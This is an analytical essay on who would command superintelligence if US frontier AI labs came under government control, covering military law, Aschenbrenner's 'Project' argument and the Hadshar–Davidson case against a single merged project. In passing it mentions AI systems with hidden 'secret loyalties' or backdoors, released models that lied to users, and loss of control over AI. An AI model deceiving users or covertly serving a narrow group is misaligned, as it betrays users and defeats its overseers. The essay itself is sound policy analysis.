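# Chain of Command in Proposals to Put Frontier AI Labs Under the National Security State

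## Chains of command, civilian control and nationalization

Policy writers have argued since 2024 over whether the United States government will take charge of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and whether it should. The best-known case for a takeover came that year from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who held that only government could supply a sane chain of command for superintelligence. The debate raises the question of who should be able to give orders to superintelligence if it becomes a military asset, and who could stop those orders. Under American law, the president gives military orders through the secretary of defense. The power to stop them is divided among Congress, the courts, the voters and the people who do the work.

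A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Some definitions are stricter. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) quoted an IBM definition that requires a system to match or exceed human beings "across any task". Congress has so far not defined AGI, although its annual defense policy law for fiscal year 2026, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), requires the Pentagon to form a committee to plan for it. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

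Superintelligence, in the sense that matters for questions of command, is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The word recently gained a second use. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, noted that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December. In a federal document from late 2026, "superintelligence" may therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot.

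### The line from the president down

A chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. Congress gave the US military's chain of command its present form in 1986, after operations such as the failed 1980 mission to Iran, where some observers saw confusion over whether the military services or the joint commands were in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command describes this history.

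Under section 162 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Combatant commands*, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and then to the head of a combatant command. That commander is a four-star officer who directs forces from several services in one region or for one function. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives advice and may pass orders along, but has no command authority. For forces outside the combatant commands, a parallel chain runs from the secretary of defense through the civilian secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

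The provision on the two steps begins with an exception, "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president can skip a link or add one. Subordinates can use the chain of command to determine whose order counts, and anyone investigating a bad order can use it to find the person who gave it, but it does not constrain the president.

An AI project's place in the military chain of command is not obvious. A laboratory that trains models is not a combatant command, and part of the government's AI work already belongs to the Department of Energy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which set policy for AI in the military and intelligence agencies, Trump told the secretary of energy to develop AI for national security missions. Unless Congress legislated first, the president would choose which official the lab reported to.

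The memorandum also defines "chain of command" as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority is exercised toward "a lawful objective". Both phrases imply a chain made up of people. If software fills some of the links, it is unclear who is left in the chain to notice that an objective is unlawful.

Civilian control is the rule that elected and appointed civilians, rather than officers, decide how the country uses military force. Eight former secretaries of defense and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs restated it in *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter in War on the Rocks. Officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to any person or office. They must carry out legal orders even when they doubt the orders are wise, because civilians have "the right to be wrong". A critic objected in War on the Rocks' *The Civilian and the State* that the letter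 covers how the military should receive orders but hardly addresses what makes an order good. The objection is fair. Civilian control protects a country from its generals but offers very little protection from a bad civilian at the top of the chain of command, which has to come from the other branches of government.

### What a president may do alone

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but does not define the role. Alexander Hamilton thought it amounted to being "first general and admiral", and the Heritage Foundation's *Commander in Chief* infers from the clause that no military force may be outside the president's control or report to another body such as Congress. If that is right, Congress could not create a military AI project that took its orders from a congressional committee. Congress would have to influence the project by passing laws, withholding money and asking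 questions.

It is unsettled how far those laws can bind a president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the president's constitutional authority describes early cases that support different answers. Before *Little v. Barreme*, Congress had allowed the Navy to seize certain ships sailing to French ports. The president's orders also covered ships coming from those ports, and the Supreme Court refused to give those orders effect. In the *Prize Cases*, the Court voted five to four to uphold Lincoln's blockade of the southern ports, which he had begun while Congress was out of session. According to the National Constitution Center, the commander-in-chief clause "may (but may not)" limit Congress's power to direct or forbid particular military actions.

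Presidents of both parties have used force without a vote of Congress, in Libya in 2011, against Syrian government targets in 2018, and against Iran-backed militias in 2021. In 2025 the second Trump administration began airstrikes on boats that it said carried drugs. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw from unauthorized hostilities after sixty days, but the administration reportedly holds that the limit does not apply to these strikes, in part because they put no American troops at risk. If that reading survives, a campaign fought by machines alone would escape the limit more easily than one fought by soldiers.

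### What Congress and the courts can do

Control of funding is the strongest tool Congress has. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep one must ask for money again, and either house can refuse by declining to pass the appropriation. Ending an operation already under way is harder, because Congress usually has to pass a bill that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2007 President Bush vetoed a war funding bill partly because it limited the military's role in Iraq, which he called an unconstitutional intrusion on his command, and the House fell short of the votes to override. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Limit U.S. Military Operations in Iraq* judged that a restriction on sending troops there appeared to be within Congress's power, "although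 not beyond debate". In 2020 President Trump vetoed a resolution to end the use of force against Iran.

The Senate also confirms the service secretaries, the combatant commanders, and promotions of officers to major, its naval equivalent, or any higher rank. A president can avoid some of these confirmations by making temporary appointments. In September 2026 both the Army and the Navy had acting secretaries, and the Army's vice chief of staff was doing the chief's job.

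Congressional committees can investigate and compel testimony, subject to exceptions such as executive privilege, but their information is incomplete. The plan that assigns missions and forces to the combatant commands is classified, and the Congressional Research Service found no publicly accessible way for Congress to track directly what each command spends.

Congress can remove the commander in chief only by impeachment. The House brings charges by simple majority and the Senate convicts by two-thirds, which it has never done to a president. The Twenty-fifth Amendment offers another route if the president is unable to serve, but the vice president and cabinet normally have to start the process, and most of them owe their posts to the president. Otherwise, voters have to wait for the next election.

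Courts get involved only when someone sues. The most important case for AI labs is the steel seizure of 1952. That April, during the Korean War, a strike was about to close most of the nation's steel mills. President Truman reasoned that nearly all weapons needed steel, so he ordered the secretary of commerce to take possession of the mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Within eight weeks, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. It found that no statute authorized the seizure and rejected the claim that a commander in chief could take private property to keep production going, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The ruling protects companies from a president who acts alone, but the Court added that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use.

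### Checks inside the chain and outside it

An internal check is a limit applied by people within the chain of command, such as an officer who refuses an order to shoot prisoners. An external check is a limit applied by a body the commander does not control, such as Congress, a court, a rival organization or an ally. The Supreme Court applied an external check in the steel case when it blocked President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills.

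Outsiders can be hard for a president to dismiss, and judges hold office for life. A president can replace insiders, but they are present when the order arrives. The two also depend on each other more than the definitions suggest. The former secretaries and chairmen wrote that a court's power to declare an order illegal is decisive in practice because the military has a duty to refuse illegal orders. Judges have no troops, so a ruling has no effect if nobody inside the chain is willing to stop. Who, or what, carries out orders therefore matters to courts and legislatures as well as to soldiers.

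### From contract to ownership

States can involve themselves in an industry to different degrees. At the light end, a government buys a lab's product under an ordinary contract, and the lab decides what to build and what to forbid. A contract can also give the government more control. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* pointed out that a company then cannot withdraw a deployed model by itself, even over safety concerns. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, though waivers of up to a year are possible. A lab can still decline to sell, but once it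 sells, it gives up much of its say over how the military uses the model, even if the state buys no shares in the lab.

A merged consortium of contractors would involve further state control. Several labs would pool their staff, chips and models in one program whose goals are set by a government office, while each company kept its own shareholders. Outright nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or operating control of the firms, involves the most state control. The gradual growth of control short of full ownership is called soft nationalization.

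In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They say the project would centralize the ability to implement safeguards and carry a low risk of misuse by outsiders. But they rate the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of locking in a bad regime as high, and they list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures the project would have to avoid. These ratings are their own judgments, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI. The danger of a power grab depends on who directs the project, and would be much the same whether the state owned the labs or hired them.

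Ownership of a firm determines who receives its profits and who may sell it, but someone other than the owners can command its staff, as happened when Truman seized the steel mills. Under his order, unless the commerce secretary provided otherwise, the companies kept their managements, collected and spent money in their own names, and could go on paying dividends. But their presidents served as "operating managers for the United States" and followed the directions of the secretary, who had the power to set wages and working conditions.

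The Court stopped Truman's seizure because the owners had not agreed to it and Congress had not authorized it. Control by contract avoids this objection because the lab agrees to it by signing. This is one reason to expect the government to gain command over AI labs through procurement long before anyone proposes to buy them.

### Five questions for any arrangement

Labels such as "public", "private" and "nationalized" are thus a poor guide to who is in charge. Five plainer questions do better:

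1. Who gives the order?
2. Who carries it out?
3. Who may refuse?
4. Who outside can see it?
5. Who outside can stop it, or remove the commander?

In the Pentagon's use of AI in late 2026, orders come down the statutory chain of command. The AGI committee that Congress required must study how commanders keep oversight of a mission when they use AI and how humans can override the AI, so lawmakers evidently take neither for granted. Soldiers still have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but vendors under the new terms can no longer switch a system off.

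*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee, which was due by 1 April. The law does not require the department to announce it, and a senator had asked for a briefing in a March letter. The committee must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public and possibly a classified annex. Congress gets quicker notice about autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its own policy on them, and explain why.

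Congress and the courts have the same formal powers to stop a military AI program as they have to stop any other military program, but using them requires knowing what the program has been ordered to do. Truman reported the steel seizure to Congress the morning after he ordered it, and the steel companies knew whom to sue. A few members of Congress might learn of an order inside a classified AI project, but potential plaintiffs might not.

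## Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for a government AGI project

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts a classified, government-led effort to build AGI and then superintelligence, which he calls "The Project." He expects it to happen whether or not anyone approves. He also thinks the country will need it, because he trusts no private company to command the resulting AI.

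### The timetable

*Situational Awareness* predicts that the government will take AGI more seriously as the models improve. Aschenbrenner expected that by 2025 or 2026, AI would earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat PhDs at raw problem-solving. In his scenario, officials in Washington grow somber around 2026 or 2027 and begin to ask whether the country needs an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The government's AGI project is running by 2027 or 2028. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors, is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

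Aschenbrenner says the mood could change faster if an AI system helped a novice make a bioweapon or hacked critical infrastructure on its own, or if investigators discovered that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs.

Aschenbrenner's two main precedents are Covid and the atomic bomb. In early 2020 the United States went from dismissing the virus to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of the country's annual output. The bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner infers that the government will step in late and clumsily, on an enormous scale. But the government eventually acted in both cases, so they cannot show how often governments fail to act on a looming danger.

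He has since shortened the schedule. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made that forecast in a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026. His hedge fund, which shares the essays' name, is betting on Anthropic, so he has a financial stake in his view of AI. The federal government has moved more slowly than he expected. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's audit of his predictions, found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars.

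### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner does not insist on nationalization. In *Situational Awareness*, he allows that the military might end up employing lab researchers, but he expects "a more suave orchestration". The labs, the large cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, and the Pentagon would deal with it much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge, which he compares to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

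He described The Project slightly differently that same month in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He likened it to Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the government placed large advance orders for Covid vaccines and private companies developed them. He also mentioned that the government could claim companies' computing power under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets it direct private industry.

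Aschenbrenner treats the working arrangements between the government and the labs as details for later, although they largely settle who takes orders from whom. A vaccine maker with a government order still runs its own laboratory, while a researcher who works at a guarded site, under constant monitoring and with limited freedom to leave, is much closer to being a soldier. Aschenbrenner also does not say which department The Project would belong to, or to whom its head would report. In a footnote he observes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished weapon, and he admits that his own version is "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard.

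### A forecast and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner twice says his main claim is descriptive, a prediction of what the government will do rather than a judgment about what it should do. One of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". When Patel pressed him, he said he had very mixed feelings about it.

The rest of the chapter seems to advocate The Project as well as predict it. Aschenbrenner calls it the only sane option. He says the country will need the government to protect the labs from spies, manage the dangers of superintelligence and lead an alliance of democracies. If a government takeover is coming anyway, he prefers an early one, so that officials have a couple of years to secure the labs and learn the subject.

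He is therefore making both a prediction and a recommendation, which need different evidence. The country could end up with a terrible chain of command even if the prediction comes true, and government command might still have been the better choice if it proves false.

### The command argument

Aschenbrenner makes the case for government command in a few dense paragraphs. In order, the steps are:

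1. Superintelligence will be a decisive weapon, at first the most powerful one in existence.
2. No chief executive or nonprofit board should have command of such a weapon.
3. Democratic societies have already decided that elected governments should control the military and its most destructive weapons.
4. The institutions that restrain those governments have lasted for centuries, whereas the special governance of an AI lab failed its first test.
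5. Therefore the government should command superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner argues in *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He repeats the claim in the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, as the first tenet of "AGI Realism", his name for his own outlook. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s.

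Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that AI differs from nuclear weapons because companies release their models to the public, and the harm comes later, when people use them maliciously. A chain of command governs the people inside it, so it does little about members of the public who misuse a model. Aschenbrenner would answer that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. He wants the government to keep the military uses for itself and let companies sell civilian products once the initial danger has passed, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers.

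Aschenbrenner's most persuasive argument is the one against trusting chief executives. He thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and that an unvetted employee could secretly use the systems for private ends. Patel agreed that he would worry about a company with a one-year lead, but hoped that several companies would keep one another in check, as they do in other industries that control vital resources. Aschenbrenner replied that computing clusters costing $100 billion or more would limit the field to two or three competitors, each desperate to stop the others from winning.

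Keeping executives from commanding superintelligence does not require the government to run the labs. The Air Force commands bombers that Boeing designed, and Boeing's chief executive cannot order an air raid. Patel suggested a similar arrangement for AI, in which the companies would stay private but would have to talk to the president's national security adviser before starting the next big training cluster. Aschenbrenner asked in return whether the head of Anthropic would then be the one to disable Chinese data centers. The government could reserve decisions about using such a weapon for itself without merging the labs.

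A better reply for Aschenbrenner would be that a company that makes bomb parts never holds a working bomb, while a company that finishes training a superintelligence has the working system on its own computers that day. If so, the government cannot wait for delivery to take control.

He also considers ordinary regulation and rejects it as too slow. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. The safety measurements look ambiguous, the latest intelligence suggests that China has stolen the model, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He wants a serious chain of command to make that decision.

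A "sane" chain of command has come to mean both one that answers to the public, unlike a chief executive with a private superintelligence, and one that can decide quickly in a crisis. These aims conflict because outside checks take time. The Supreme Court took almost eight weeks to stop Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In the year Aschenbrenner describes, the facts of such a case would change several times before the court ruled.

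### The safeguards he names

The argument depends on what restrains the government once it is in command. Aschenbrenner names most of the restraints in the chapter and its footnotes, and adds two in the interview. The table sorts them into internal and external checks.

| Safeguard | Type | Standing in his account |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and laws | Internal when officials obey them, external when courts enforce them | Already exists |
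| Courts | External | Already exists |
| Norms and shared commitment to liberal democracy | Mostly internal | Already exists |
| Generals who refuse illegal orders | Internal | Already exists |
| Congress appropriates the money | External | Expected |
| Congress knows about The Project | External | Suggested in a footnote |
| Senate confirms key officials | External | Suggested in a footnote |
| Allies share in the effort | External | Hoped for |
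| First Amendment | External | Expected, in the interview |
| AI systems that follow the constitution | Internal | Proposed, in the interview |

The existing safeguards are those of American government in general. Aschenbrenner only expects, suggests or hopes for safeguards specific to The Project.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says that Congress will likely have to take part, both because of the sums involved and to provide checks and balances. He notes in a footnote that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. He thinks the country "probably shouldn't repeat that", and goes as far as suggesting Senate confirmation for key officials. Confirmation would give senators one chance to question the head of The Project, unless the president filled the post with an acting official. Congress's power to withhold money would matter most while the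 government was still buying chips and building power plants, and probably less once the machines were running.

Aschenbrenner models his proposed alliance on the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, partly because they would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. A real veto for an ally would be one of the strongest external checks on his list. But legislatures and voters could not hold anyone to the terms of a secret pact between heads of government, because they would not know what the terms were.

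The list also includes few ways to remove a bad commander. Aschenbrenner trusts democratic governments to control the military, but he doesn't name elections or impeachment.

Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner asks how the checks and balances will work and what a sane chain of command looks like, and answers that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out." He considers these questions so important that he dismisses almost all other AI governance politics as a sideshow. Yet in the footnote to that passage, he appeals to scholars of scientific and economic progress to work out how to make The Project effective, and asks no one to work out how to restrain it.

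Aschenbrenner's argument has a serious gap. He prefers the government to the labs because the government has checks on its power, yet he concedes that hardly anyone has designed checks for power over AGI. His argument supports choosing a well-checked government project over an unchecked chief executive, but it doesn't show that the actual project would be well checked.

### Tested institutions, whoever governs

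Aschenbrenner relies on history to fill the gap. He calls his argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted institutions developed over generations more than ones reformers designed from scratch. He told Patel that American checks and balances have held for more than 200 years and through several technological revolutions. The US military could already kill every civilian in the country, but it does not. Lab governance, by contrast, collapsed at its first test, by which he evidently means November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back.

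The comparison is lopsided because one failure at one company is weak evidence about what better-designed lab governance could do. The failure at OpenAI was also specifically a failure to remove the person in charge, and the federal government has little experience with that either. The nearest case is Richard Nixon, who resigned in 1974 when conviction looked likely.

Patel also challenged the other half of the comparison, saying that American institutions have almost broken several times and that a country that has avoided dictatorship for so long is a rare exception. He compared Aschenbrenner's confidence to believing that nuclear war must be unlikely because there hasn't been one in eighty years. Aschenbrenner answered that the institutions did hold. Their record includes a civil war, so it supports him only up to a point, but he can also cite recent evidence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*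 lists the peaceful transfer of power after the 2024 election and several Supreme Court rulings against the executive in 2025.

The same audit uses Burke's ideas against Aschenbrenner. Burke warned that radical changes to institutions cause unintended damage, even when reformers have good aims. On that view, a Burkean should want stronger governance inside the labs, slower state involvement and several firms working in parallel. A crash program that puts frontier research under one accelerated command looks like the opposite. Aschenbrenner can reply that superintelligence will upset the old order anyway, and that he wants to hand it to the oldest institutions available. This is a reasonable defense of putting the government in charge, but it does not show that the government's checks will work on an organization he calls unprecedented.

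The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness. Aschenbrenner argues that society keeps nuclear weapons in check through laws and institutions rather than by giving private companies arsenals. That is true of who may own the weapons, but the president alone decides whether to launch them, as Gibbons stresses, so Aschenbrenner's best example of a tested chain of command ends in one person's judgment. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this sole authority.

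Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the country will need the government "regardless of the Administration". Five months before the 2024 election, Patel objected that Donald Trump was the most likely president for 2025. Patel saw no reason to trust Trump with the means to stage a coup if nobody should trust the head of a lab with them. Aschenbrenner did not discuss Trump in his answer, and returned to the 200-year record, Congress, the courts and the allies.

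Aschenbrenner was right to answer in terms of institutions, since a safeguard that works only under a trustworthy president offers little protection. But the checks would then have to hold against the worst president voters might plausibly elect, with control of superintelligence. He never works through such a case, though one of his footnotes shows how hard it would be for the checks to hold. In it, he says that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the help of employees, most of whom AI would already have replaced, but he does not ask whether a president would still need the generals.

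### Whether the forecast brings itself about

Some critics in the AI safety field dispute that The Project is inevitable and argue that predicting it helps bring it about. They draw on securitization, a theory from international relations, which holds that a danger becomes a matter of national security only when people with standing describe it as a threat to the nation's survival and the relevant audience accepts the description. Secrecy, emergency budgets and state control, which would normally meet resistance, then become acceptable.

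Applied to AI, the theory implies that The Project depends on persuasion. A trillion-dollar computing cluster is hard to justify in ordinary politics. It becomes much easier to justify once officials believe they are in a race for survival with China, as *Situational Awareness* argues they are. The critics would rather describe superintelligence as a danger to all of humanity, which would favor restraint and agreements between rivals.

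They can also cite races that turned out to be partly imaginary. American scientists built the atomic bomb out of fear of a German one, although Germany had decided against a full-scale program in 1942. In the late 1950s the United States hurried to close a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

Two months after the essays appeared, Kannegieter (2024) gave a related warning in *AI Timelines and National Security* that leaders can justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs, if they think the contest for superintelligence is existential and will end within a few years. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis. Kannegieter thought the stakes were false because he doubted that AI could advance so quickly, and those doubts have held up poorly. His warning still applies, because leaders can abuse a real emergency as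 easily as an invented one.

Official language has moved closer to Aschenbrenner's. Gibbons recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its 2024 report to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the secretary of energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Neither fact shows that Aschenbrenner caused the shift, since the comparison with the bomb was common and officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

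This is also the best reply to the charge. Most of the triggers on Aschenbrenner's list do not depend on his essays. A government that sees an AI system break into a power grid will react whether or not anyone predicted it. Patel said that when he asked policy staff in Washington about nationalization, they explained how difficult it would be and how long it had been since the government had done it. When he asked about superintelligence in particular, they conceded that the government probably would nationalize that. If they were right, a writer who keeps quiet would not prevent the takeover and would only leave everyone unprepared for it.

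Aschenbrenner told Patel that he would welcome a deal with China on mutual restraint but expected an early one to collapse, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat if a three-month lead could win the contest. He would offer terms only once the democracies were clearly ahead.

The reply works well for the claim that the government will get involved, but less well for the form its involvement will take. Whether the labs merge, how much stays secret and how early Congress hears about it are political choices, and a widely read forecast can influence them. Here Aschenbrenner was clearly trying to persuade. He complained to Patel that nobody had stood up and told AI researchers that their work was the most important thing for US security.

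### Whether AI is a weapon or an industry

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts Aschenbrenner's claims that investment will grow enormously, that it will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a government takeover follows from them.

Tabarrok's main counterexample is electricity. Every tank and missile depends on it, directly or through the factories that make them, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity, and private firms produce most of it today. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet followed the same pattern. He argues that governments can leave such industries open because they need to guard only the last few steps. Anyone can buy electricity and many companies understand jet engines, but nobody can build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons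 are the exception, since the government oversees an unusually large share of their supply chain.

Tabarrok agrees that governments will fight to lock everyone else out of AGI if it is a single system that can carry out any task on command. But he expects something closer to "intelligence on tap", which users must combine with their own tools and information before it does anything special. He cites Aschenbrenner's own account of the models of 2024, in which GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of a set of real software problems, while Devin, a coding product that surrounds a model with extra software, solved between 14 and 23 percent. On this view, the military could add its secret tools and data at the end, and the base models could stay on the open market.

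This is hard to reconcile with what Tabarrok has already granted. A model that can do every cognitive job can also write the surrounding software and work out many of the secret final steps. As the system becomes more general, the government has less left to guard separately. The electricity comparison fits the AI of 2024 better than it fits the superintelligence the argument is about.

The best reply to Tabarrok's essay came from a reader who argued that advanced AI, unlike electricity, has a single hard step that a government could deny to a rival. Training a frontier model takes a vast cluster of scarce chips and produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that a spy can steal. The reader compared this step to uranium enrichment, the difficult step that makes it possible to monitor nuclear programs. A government that wants to keep AGI from China has strong reasons to protect the weights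 and the chips, and eventually to control the researchers who know how to train the models more cheaply. Another reader thought that officials would take effective control of any AGI as soon as they saw it working, perhaps without telling the public.

The bottleneck makes heavy government involvement likely, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the government must be in command. The government can protect a file from spies by vetting staff, guarding buildings and restricting chip sales, while the company still decides what to train and whom to serve. Aschenbrenner told Patel that, at the very least, intelligence agencies would have to run security for the labs, and that they would then be "controlling access to everything". This is a fair warning that responsibility for security can grow into command. But an agency that gradually took command this way would do so without a vote in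 Congress or a confirmed official at its head.

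## The objection that a single project removes outside checks

If the government takes command of frontier AI, it still has to choose between running one project and overseeing several. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to merge. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson worry mainly that a merger would give too much power to whoever ran the merged project, partly because it would have no rivals to keep it in check.

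Hadshar and Davidson use "centralization" to mean merging all the Western projects developing AGI, or shutting down all but the leading one. Either would require substantial government involvement, though not necessarily full nationalization. They treat "Western" as roughly "American", because even Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, relies mostly on data centers in the United States.

### How a merger concentrates power

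A merged project would hold the chips, money and researchers now divided among several labs. It would also lose its rivals, the outsiders best able to notice wrongdoing. Engineers at a rival lab know how to train and test frontier models, and their employer gains if customers stop trusting a competitor. Congressional investigators may be just as keen to find the truth but usually lack the expertise.

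Hadshar and Davidson are especially worried about secret loyalties, which are hidden biases that make an AI system favor its developers or some small group. The system might give advice that subtly serves the group, or it might contain a backdoor. With only one project, fewer independent experts could find the bias. They admit in a footnote that competition can also weaken checks, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse to skip them. They cite no case of one lab exposing another, so the value of rivals as a check is plausible but unmeasured.

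Competition also spreads the technology, because a lab with competitors has to sell good models early and cheaply or lose its customers. A lab without competitors can keep its best models to itself. When *Should there be just one western AGI project?* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people could wait a few more years for the benefits. One of its two authors replied that the problem was the massive gap in power between those with advanced AI and those without, rather than the wait, and that even a short-lived gap would make totalitarianism more likely.

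Another reader doubted that a monopolist would hoard its models when it could charge exorbitant prices for them. The reply was that the monopolist could sell weaker models at a large markup and use its best ones to extend its lead. The reader mostly accepted this, but said the monopolist would still be strongly tempted to sell its best models.

A merger would also bring the project closer to the president. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the president and other officials have limited attention. A single project would get more of that attention and more of the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

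Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why that independence matters. A government starts with far more force than any company, and it can monitor a company and seize it if it becomes too powerful, but "the same constraints do not bind government-led AGI projects". A merger under government control therefore removes two outside checks, because there are no longer rivals who could expose the project or a separate state that could take it over. *AGI and World Government* still argues for a government project over a private one, because corporate governance was not designed to handle political power. It calls for several democratic governments to share control.

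### Rules that a leader can reverse

A single project could have checks of its own. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The government could also require the project to be open about its capabilities and risks, or forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in media companies. But they think these measures would be less robust than real competitors because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The president can lift a disclosure rule that the head of the project finds inconvenient, but the head of one lab cannot make a rival lab stop competing. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that came close to explaining what would stop a project from ignoring its own rules once it had huge amounts of power.

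Separate labs also depend on government policy. They exist because the government lets them, and antitrust law, which Hadshar and Davidson expect to hinder a monopoly, is itself a policy. But removing a rival company would meet more resistance than dropping a rule inside a classified project. Dropping the rule might take one memo that no outsider reads, while a president would have to take the company from owners who may object and sue, as the steel companies did in 1952.

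It would also be hard to split the labs up again. Patel told Aschenbrenner that nationalization was irreversible, "a one-way function", and asked why a country should not wait for more evidence about how fast AI would advance. Aschenbrenner, who expects a late and clumsy intervention, replied that the government would not act before the situation was clear. This answers the charge of haste but makes the problem of reversal worse, because officials who merge the labs in a panic have little time to write good rules and no rival lab to fall back on if the rules fail.

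Hadshar and Davidson doubt that economic forces would produce a single project anyway. Rising training costs favor fewer labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two labs can split the revenue and both survive. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned that the leading lab could pull far ahead once AI automates AI research. To prevent this, the government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Or it could require the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, though a president could drop either requirement too.

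### An uncertain verdict

Hadshar and Davidson consider it "very unclear" whether centralization would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. They warn that they could easily be wrong, for instance if someone designed a single project with robust checks or if regulation failed to restrain competing labs. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent. A reader who thinks it much higher could reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship if a merger gave developers more time for safety work. Hadshar and Davidson think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects.

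They find the effects on racing and security hard to predict. A merger would end the race between American companies, but regulation might also curb it, and companies already compete to look responsible. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and a president who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to slow down. The project would be better defended against theft but also a more attractive target.

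In a later reply on LessWrong, one of the two authors said they had become more worried about racing, both because several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users and because of other conversations. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. This fits the argument about checks, because a second lab supplies the first independent expert, while a sixth adds little scrutiny and one more competitor to the race.

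### Whether one project is easier to secure or stop

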